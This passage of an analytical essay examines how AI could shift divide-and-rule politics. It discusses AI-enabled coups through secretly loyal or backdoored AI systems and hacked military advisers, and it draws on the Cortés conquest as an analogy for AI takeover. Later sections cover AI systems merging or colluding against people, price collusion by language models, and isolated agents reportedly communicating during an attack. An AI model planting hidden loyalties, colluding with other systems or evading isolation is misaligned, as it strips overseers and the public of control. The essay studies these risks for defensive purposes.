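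The ruler may gain even if people discover the fake accounts. Once the coast people know that many hill accounts are false, they have reason to doubt a sincere offer of alliance from the hill people, and anyone can dismiss an inconvenient speaker as a bot. The platform's defences could also hurt the opposition, because the most promising ones look for accounts that act together in suspicious ways, and a real protest movement also produces sudden bursts of similar messages.

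So far the evidence is much weaker than the theory. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran false accounts on Twitter before the 2016 American election, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The agency used human staff, and AI could do their work at much lower cost. But in October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. The researchers expect people and AI to work together first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility while AI supplies volume and translation. In one state-backed campaign they cite, operators produced more articles after adopting AI, without a detectable loss of credibility.

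Their study concerns Africa, where only an estimated 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025 and radio was the most widely used source of news. Fake social media accounts therefore can't reach most people there directly. But many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who pass news on to everyone else are online, and a listener who hears a false story on the radio has no account to inspect. The study's two main cases suggest that a government's organisation also matters. In Mali many rival groups compete to influence opinion online, whereas Ethiopia's government has been better able to organise its own campaigns.

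### Doing without soldiers and officials

Monitoring and persuasion help a ruler manage people he still needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen when he no longer needs them. The person seizing power might be a president, a general or the head of an AI company, and the country might be a democracy.

The argument starts from la Boétie's observation that nobody rules alone. A ruler needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. On this account, established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a colonel who would like to join a coup has to worry that no one else will.

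The next premise is that AI will be able to do these people's work. The paper considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 it said such technology was far beyond what existed, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. If the technology takes fifty years to arrive, the danger the paper describes is also that far off.

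Unless the plotters can build their own army, they also need armies and governments to adopt such systems. The authors expect the armed forces to be cautious, but think fear of falling behind a rival could overcome that caution, especially in a war. Governments might also automate offices to save money or improve services, with no thought of a coup.

A few people must then be able to control the systems, leaving aside the possibility that the systems pursue aims of their own. The authors describe three ways in which this could happen:

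1. The systems are openly loyal to a leader. A president insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the president, but never settle what they should do when the two conflict.
2. The systems are secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company has his systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, which pass it on to later generations. Years later the army buys robots that pass every test and still take his orders.
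3. A few people have AI that nobody else can match. They use it to break into the army's robots, or to design and build weapons in secret without human workers who might report them.

Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims until a chosen moment. A 2025 paper concedes that such deception was basic and easy to detect, but argues that it could become much harder to detect if AI systems took over building new ones and few people saw how they did it.

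Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. In one of the paper's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An officer who would have resisted alongside others now thinks he would be alone.

If these premises hold, a ruler has less need to divide his subjects. In the example of the hills and the coast, each people gained 6 from a joint revolt because the ruler couldn't survive without them. If machines can run the country and defend the palace, even a joint revolt might gain them nothing. The confidence threshold would then rise to 1. In Forethought's account, the new ruler could even replace the supporters who helped him take power, so he would have few of Myerson's captains left to pay.

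The ruler might also get most of his income from taxes on AI companies, as some rulers do from oil. He would then lose little money when his subjects quarrel, as in Kenkel's example of the ruler with a mine.

### Keeping more than one person in control

Under one set of proposals, AI companies would train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties. They would also record how their own staff use the systems, let outside auditors search for hidden loyalties, and protect the systems from the companies' own executives. Governments would make sure that no one person can command enough military AI to seize power. They would buy military AI from several suppliers, and give legislators and independent auditors access to systems as capable as the president's.

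Splitting the command of military AI resembles the counterbalancing rulers have used to protect themselves from their armies, except that it would protect the country from the ruler. Having several suppliers helps only if they are independent. If they all design their robots with the same company's AI, that company could plant a hidden loyalty in every robot. For the same reason, the authors advise against merging a country's AI companies into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

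A leader who wants to seize power could try to remove these safeguards first. The paper argues that a government can't change a company's terms of service on its own, and that legislators, companies and others who would lose influence could resist. It also argues that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The point about terms of service is weaker if the government can threaten to take over the company. Resistance by all these groups is more promising, but it requires them to act together, which rulers try to prevent.

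### When nobody is sure what has happened

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar gave reasons why such resistance might fail. She thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Elections would continue, but AI systems owned by a few companies would help parties choose candidates, and a small group would decide the important questions in private. She acknowledges the objection that almost everyone would lose, including many people who are powerful now, but thinks they might not understand what was happening in time to stop it.

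Companies and governments could keep their best systems and their agreements with each other secret. People might struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent change in who holds power, especially if a war or mass unemployment distracted them. Powerful people could also use AI to confuse the public, or pay some of those who lose out enough to keep them quiet.

Confusion can prevent joint action without fooling everybody. Suppose a president takes personal command of the army's robots. The hill people and the coast people will each resist if they recognise this as a seizure of power and think the other group is at least 70% likely to join them. If each group has a 90% chance of recognising the seizure, a group that recognises it will expect the other to join, and will resist. If conflicting reports lower that chance to 60%, even a group that understands what the president has done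 will not resist.

This argument applies better to slow changes than to sudden ones. Nepalis didn't need an expert to tell them the government had blocked social media. But when decisions pass gradually from ministries to a company's software, no single event alerts people to the change. Hadshar also concedes that people might stop using AI for information if it became bad enough. She is more worried about systems reliable enough that people keep using them. Her remedies include public fact-checking tools and access to the best AI for judges, legislators and journalists.

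### What frightened people don't reveal

Fear can also make a ruler's information less reliable. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that censorship and repression leave a government with poor data for predicting dissent. People who are afraid to criticise the ruler sound much like people who admire him, and software trained on their words will confuse the two.

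Suppose a city of one million contains 1,000 people who would join an illegal strike. Software flags 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The police get a list of about 10,800 people, of whom 800 would actually strike. If the would-be strikers learn to write like loyal citizens and the software flags only 20 percent of them, the police have to investigate about 50 people for each one they find, and they still miss 800. A ruler who fills the city's forums with fake supporters could make this worse, because the software may learn from the fake posts.

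This objection is not decisive, because rulers can find opponents by more than what they say. A camera can identify a marcher whatever he writes online, and phone records can show whom he met. The Chinese police seem to have benefited somewhat from facial recognition despite heavy censorship. False alarms also matter less when the punishment is easy to impose, as it was for the officials in Henan who used a health app to keep bank depositors at home. To settle how serious the problem is, researchers would have to test whether the same software predicts protest less accurately where censorship is stricter, even when it can use people's movements as well as their words.

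### Engineers instead of captains

A ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines still needs people to build and repair the machines and supply them with chips and electricity. These people could refuse to help him, or design the machines to obey them instead of him. He might therefore depend on them as he once depended on his captains.

The new set could be much smaller, though. The 3,000 or so men of military age in Saddam Hussein's tribe couldn't fill an army division, but they might be enough to guard and maintain an automated one. A ruler can pay 3,000 people more generously than 50,000, and watch them more closely. But small groups can act together more easily, and 3,000 engineers who can all shut down the army's computers are more dangerous than the same number of riflemen. The ruler would have good reason to divide the work so that no group of engineers could shut the computers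 down alone.

Governments that import their surveillance systems depend on foreigners instead. A supplier that can withhold repairs or updates has some power over the ruler, but may use it to get a better price or a military base rather than to help his subjects.

A ruler's dependence on the people who maintain his AI systems protects the public only if those people can stop the systems, he cannot replace them, and they are willing to act together on the public's behalf. Researchers at Forethought expect these workers to become easier to replace, because AI could eventually take over AI research and physical work too. Until then, a ruler who alienated all his engineers at once would be in serious trouble.

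### The years before the machines are ready

Forethought agrees that full automation will take time. While it is under way, the people the ruler plans to replace can still strike or disobey.

Suppose a general strike succeeds if it stops at least half of a country's work, and the government automates a tenth of that work each year. The remaining workers can still win after five years, but not after six. Yet even after five years, only a fifth of them will lose their jobs in the next year, and the others can hope to keep theirs. By the time most of the remaining workers are in danger, a strike can no longer succeed. A ruler can shorten the time workers have to act by automating the police and the army first, so that he can break a strike by force while people still do nearly all the other work.

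The delay would be decisive if workers and soldiers recognised the danger early, trusted one another to act, and could secure safeguards that would last after the ruler no longer needed workers or soldiers. A strike that won only higher pay would not stop or slow their replacement.

Police in China have moved only a little in this direction. Departments that bought facial recognition hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. The departments needed fewer people on the street but still needed people to interpret the software's output. Language models may now be able to do some of that work too.

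## AI systems as parties that divide or are divided

An AI system with aims of its own would be a new party to the contest, unlike AI that a human ruler uses to watch or replace people. It might start out much weaker than all of humanity together, as an emperor is weaker than all his subjects, so it could gain from human divisions. The companies that build AI could also gain from them if people resisted their plans. But there may be many AI systems with different aims, and people might hope to keep those systems from combining too.

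### Five hundred men in Mexico

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquests to argue that an AI system wouldn't need overwhelming power to take over. All three conquerors relied on local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, but its capital fell two years later. Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with even fewer men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, although his enemies had more cannons in several battles.

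Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain this. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century.

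By this reasoning, an AI system would need only the kind of advantage that Cortés had over his opponents, not miraculous weapons or the ability to persuade anybody of anything. Kokotajlo imagines a war between groups of people in which the side with AI advisers wins. By the end the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

He presents this as a blog post by someone who isn't a historian. When readers objected that smallpox explained much of the conquerors' success, he limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but it killed a great many people in Mexico during the war.

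### What the Tlaxcalans wanted

By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors for the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to the Publishers Weekly review, he argues that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives".

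The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades and wasn't under their rule. It fought the Spaniards and then joined them in September 1519, so Kokotajlo is wrong to describe it as a city that was thinking of rebelling when Cortés took shelter there in 1520. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), explains that its leaders probably expected the usual arrangement in central Mexico, where a victorious city took tribute from the others but left their government and religion alone. They had no reason to foresee that Spain was beginning to build an empire that controlled its subjects directly.

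The Spaniards may also have looked like ideal partners to the Tlaxcalans because they were strong enough to change the outcome of a war but apparently too few to rule the country afterwards. The Tlaxcalans could not know that thousands more would follow from Spain.

Restall has a low opinion of Cortés's cunning. HistoryNet reports that he considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" and credits his victories to other captains, smallpox and native allies. In Restall's account, the Aztec emperor Montezuma was trying to use the Spaniards for his own purposes. Montezuma also had a chance to divide them. When a larger Spanish force landed in 1520 to arrest Cortés, Spanish accounts report that Montezuma exchanged messages with its commander. But Cortés defeated the newcomers first and took the survivors into his own army.

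The surviving records make it hard to judge who was using whom. Spaniards who wanted rewards from the king played down their allies' part. The Tlaxcalans also wanted something from the king, and *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* describes their claim to have saved Cortés's life during the siege. Tlaxcalan pictures of the first meeting show people giving the Spaniards turkeys, but a map by the neighbouring Otomi, who fought beside the Tlaxcalans in the first battles against the Spaniards, shows horsemen beheading people.

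If Restall is right, Kokotajlo's explanation is weaker, but his warning doesn't depend on that explanation. Even if Cortés was a mediocre captain, he ended up on the winning side of a war between much larger powers, and Spain later broke its treaties with the allies who had won the war. Kokotajlo points out that his conclusion is stronger if Cortés had no special skill.

The word "quickly" is harder to defend. Tlaxcala kept a good deal of self-government through the rest of the sixteenth century, as a recognised "Indian Republic" whose people kept fighting in Spain's wars. Spanish control spread over decades, while epidemics killed most of the native population, and the argument about AI includes nothing comparable to those epidemics. An AI system would also need human allies with armies or something equally useful, and those allies might have their own AI systems advising them. Unlike Montezuma,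 an AI company can study the newcomer before letting it in, and may be able to switch it off.

The analogy works best from the Tlaxcalans' point of view. The Aztecs were a real enemy, Cortés didn't have to create the hostility between the two peoples, and allying with him was reasonable given what the Tlaxcalans knew. A government losing a war might accept help from an AI system it didn't fully trust for the same reason. It might also misjudge its ally's numbers, as the Tlaxcalans did, because one AI adviser can be copied a million times.

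### A movement in pieces

AI companies could gain from divisions among people much sooner, even if no AI system has aims of its own. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people and an opponent that wants to go ahead with it.

The movement has *m* parts, the opponent has *n* parts, and the opponent is *s* times as strong overall. Each side's strength is split evenly among its parts, and one part from each side fights at a time. Write *x* for *sm*/*n*, which is how strong one of the opponent's parts is compared with one of the movement's. The movement then wins any single battle with probability 1/(1 + *x*). It wins the whole conflict if it gets *n* victories ahead, and loses if it falls *m* behind. Its overall chance of winning is

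*q* = (1 − *x*ᵐ)/(1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ)

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) when *x* is exactly 1. Suppose that the opponent has two parts and is twice as strong. A movement in two parts has an *x* of 2, so its chance is (1 − 4)/(1 − 16), or 0.20.

| Parts in the movement | Chance against an opponent twice as strong | Chance against an opponent half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

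Splitting a movement makes each part weaker, but it gives the movement a chance to recover from losing its first battle, which would finish a united one. Against a weak opponent, this second chance is worth slightly more than the lost strength. But Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever the opponent is strong enough.

Uniting also requires members to compromise, or to pay to support people whose troubles they don't yet share. Suppose that victory would be worth 1 a year to each member, starting next year, and that uniting two parts into one raises the chance of victory from 0.20 to 0.33. If members value each year at 0.9 of the one before, that increase is worth 1.2 to each member now. If they value each year at only half of the one before, it is worth about 0.13. Short-sighted members will therefore refuse to unite if it requires a sacrifice of 0.5, which more patient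 members would accept.

Whether members unite also depends on how strong they think the opponent is. If they think it is half as strong as they are, they see no reason to unite, because they expect to do better as two parts than as one. If they think it is ten times as strong, they expect uniting to raise their chance only from about 0.01 to 0.03, which is worth 0.2 to a patient member. So at a cost of 0.5, patient members unite if they believe the opponent is twice as strong, but not if they think it is harmless or unbeatable. The opponent could keep them apart by convincing them of either of these.

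Even a worthwhile union may fail in the model because every member must agree to it, and a member who expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by voting for it.

Park and Tegmark apply this to their own cause, which they call the "pro-human movement". They think it is split between people whose work AI already threatens, such as artists and actors, and people whose work it will threaten later. In 2022 some artists wanted to act against image generators at once, while others thought the danger was exaggerated. Within a year the images had improved enormously, and Park and Tegmark argue that the artists who waited had probably missed their chance.

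It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said on a podcast that misuse of existing AI tools would be a big challenge whether or not there was an existential crisis later. Park and Tegmark suggest that this encourages listeners to see present and future harms as rival concerns. It may, but he could just have been giving his opinion, and one remark can't show that he meant to divide anyone or succeeded.

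The mathematics would apply equally well to a group of companies resisting regulation, so it can't show whether the movement deserves to win. It also can't show that all the supposed members have a common interest. A translator who lost her job to AI may have a brother whose life depends on a drug that AI helped discover. The model allows for members whom victory would harm, but someone still has to find out how many there are.

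The same formula shows why people might want to divide the other side. A united movement facing an opponent twice as strong has a 0.33 probability of winning if that opponent has two parts, and 0.52 if it has four.

### Setting one system against another

Suppose several companies build AI systems more capable than people, and no company is sure it has given its system the right aims. If the systems' aims conflict with one another as well as with ours, people could reward each system for checking the others' work and exposing their plots.

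*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where we don't want them to, such as in markets where firms are supposed to compete. People who try to keep AI systems from colluding are in the ruler's position, because they lose if the systems cooperate.

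Hammond and colleagues also list weak commitment and trust as a danger, because agents that can't make believable promises may miss gains they all want. The same weakness would protect people who rely on keeping AI systems from combining.

Divisions between AI systems might not last. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AI systems with two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain, enforce contracts and worry about what the other is hiding. They can also merge, but then they need managers who may not serve the owners. Two AI systems might avoid most of these problems by building a third system that pursued a mixture of their goals and handing everything over to it.

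Suppose the hill people would win a war against the coast people with a probability of 0.8. Both would save lives by drawing lots at the same odds instead of fighting. But the hill people could attack anyway if they lost the draw, so agreeing to it would raise the coast people's risk of defeat from 0.8 to 0.96. The coast people refuse, and the two peoples fight. If both could hand their weapons to a successor that was certain to respect the draw, neither would have the means to break the agreement.

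They would still have to agree on the successor's goals. If fighting over something worth 10 would leave each side with 3 on average, any division that gives each side more than 3 is better for both than war, but each will want the larger share. Better enforcement doesn't determine which division they choose, although both have good reason to settle on one.

### Would their laws protect us?

Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a response to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared a future full of capable machines to a foreign country where people might retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, but they can live well there if the inhabitants respect property and apply the same law to everyone. Dai replied that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason to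 maintain laws that also protected people.

He also saw a difficulty for AI safety. If people can switch off or change one system, another that nobody can switch off may be unwilling to merge with it. The safer system would then be at a disadvantage against systems that could combine freely.

Guive Assadi has defended a view close to Hanson's. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he argued that AI systems with their own property wouldn't rob or kill people, because that would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to them. An AI system that watched stronger ones rob people would also have to consider whether it might be next. It would be like the bystander in Che and colleagues' model, which helps the victim only if the attack makes it fear for itself.

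An older AI system would have good reason for that fear if the strongest systems took property from everyone who had become less useful. If they took it only from humans, the older system would learn much less about its own prospects. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi accepts that his argument works only if the systems would lose more than they gained by switching to a new rule. He names three rules they might switch to: property for a single superintelligence, for AI systems only, or for anything with a superhuman ability to coordinate, which is the rule that worries Dai.

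### The weak state's offer

Some critics of playing AI systems against each other think the plan can fail even if the systems never merge. They compare people to a small tribe, and the AI systems to two industrial nations that visit it and hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead the first nation's men into a trap in return for the second nation's protection. The offer is good, and the second nation considers it. But the nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and at one meeting the second nation hints at the offer to win a small point. The first nation now expects a trap, so the tribe's offer is worth less, and the first nation can make a better one. The nations settle with each other at the tribe's expense, though they hate each other as much as before.

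The tribe loses because it is absent from most of the meetings. AI systems might be able to exchange thousands of proposals while a human committee reads the first one.

Colonial powers often fought each other, and weaker peoples sometimes gained from it. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina and never became a colony, partly because neither empire wanted the other to have it. Its kings handled their weak position well, but they still lost a large part of their territory. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up to Bangkok, and Siam had to give up its territory east of the Mekong. In 1896 Britain and France agreed, without including Siam, to leave the central part of the country independent.

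Siam also had an army, a government and something both empires wanted. People would start with much more, since they own the computers and power stations. Their position would weaken as they handed these over to the systems they were trying to divide.

### Reading another system's mind

AI systems could in principle make promises that people can't. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He took the single-round prisoners' dilemma, where each player normally does better by cheating, and let each player submit a program that could read the other's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program cheats, so neither gains by switching programs.

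This works because a referee runs the programs that the players submit. *How could AIs see each other's source code* asks how a system running outside a game could prove what code it is running now, let alone what it will run next year. It could hand over a copy for inspection, but the copy might be fake. An inspector could examine the machine itself, but would have to know that there were no other machines.

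Reading the right code may not help much either, because today's most capable systems are neural networks, vast tables of numbers produced by training, and researchers can explain only part of what those numbers do. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares reading another AI's code to looking at a person's brain scan. It also expresses doubt that future systems will have explicit goals in a form they could combine. Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, similarly says that nobody knows whether it is practical to prove how a neural network will behave. One reply there is that later superintelligent systems might not be neural networks.

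If verification stays hard, AI systems with different aims will keep distrusting each other. But people face the same difficulty when they try to determine an AI system's aims. A method that lets companies confirm that their systems are trustworthy might also let those systems confirm it to each other.

Others reply to Dai that AI systems will get better at coordinating gradually. Current systems can't merge. Some will become better than people at coordinating, but people will probably hand over important decisions when the systems are only somewhat better, long before they coordinate perfectly. Control would become concentrated step by step, and people who noticed could stop handing over decisions while the harm was still limited. In the meantime, systems of unequal strength would have the usual reasons to prefer laws and trade to war.

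This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects a perfectly united bloc of machines to appear overnight, but it is less convincing about what people would do with the warning. They may miss a slow change, and each company that slowed down would fear losing business to those that didn't. People would have to act together against the companies or the systems, and could stay divided for the usual reasons.

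### What language models do in games

Several research teams have used games to test whether language models cooperate. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of AI agents share a resource, such as fish in a lake, that would run out if they took too much. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Groups did much better when the agents could talk to each other.

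Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) let agents built on the same model give resources to one another over several generations, with new agents learning from the most successful earlier ones. Groups running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than groups running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Claude groups did even better when agents could spend resources to punish those who gave too little, but this option didn't help the other two models. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

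Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found a more objectionable kind of cooperation in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models soon charged more than competition would have allowed, although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. This counts as collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms, even though the firms had not merged and nobody had proved intent.

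Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) put language models in a setting closer to Tennenholtz's game by having them write programs that could read each other's code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and some were deceptive, so seeing the other side's code doesn't guarantee trust, at least for models at this level of ability.

These experiments used small stakes and models much weaker than those of 2026, so the failures in them offer little reassurance. None of the agents had a lasting aim to defend against people or against each other. Results for agents running the same model may also be weak evidence about systems from rival companies. In a case outside the laboratory, AI agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an August 2026 report by the research organisation METR.

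### Paying an AI informer

People might not need to keep every AI system apart, because a conspiracy among them could fail if one member reported it. The earlier circle of ten human plotters had only a 60 percent chance of containing no informer, because each member separately had a 5 percent chance of informing. Ten copies of one AI model would probably all inform or all keep quiet, so at the same 5 percent risk, the chance that none of them informs is closer to 95 percent.

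Companies could improve the odds by using models from different developers, trained in different ways. They could also offer a reward for information, as Stapenhurst and Clausen's regulator does. The reward would have to compete with whatever the systems expected to gain by combining, which could be enormous, and companies would struggle to make it credible. A company might promise never to delete a system that exposed the others, but the system couldn't sue if later management broke the promise. The property rights that Assadi proposes would let it sue, but it could also use its property to help the systems it was supposed to inform on.
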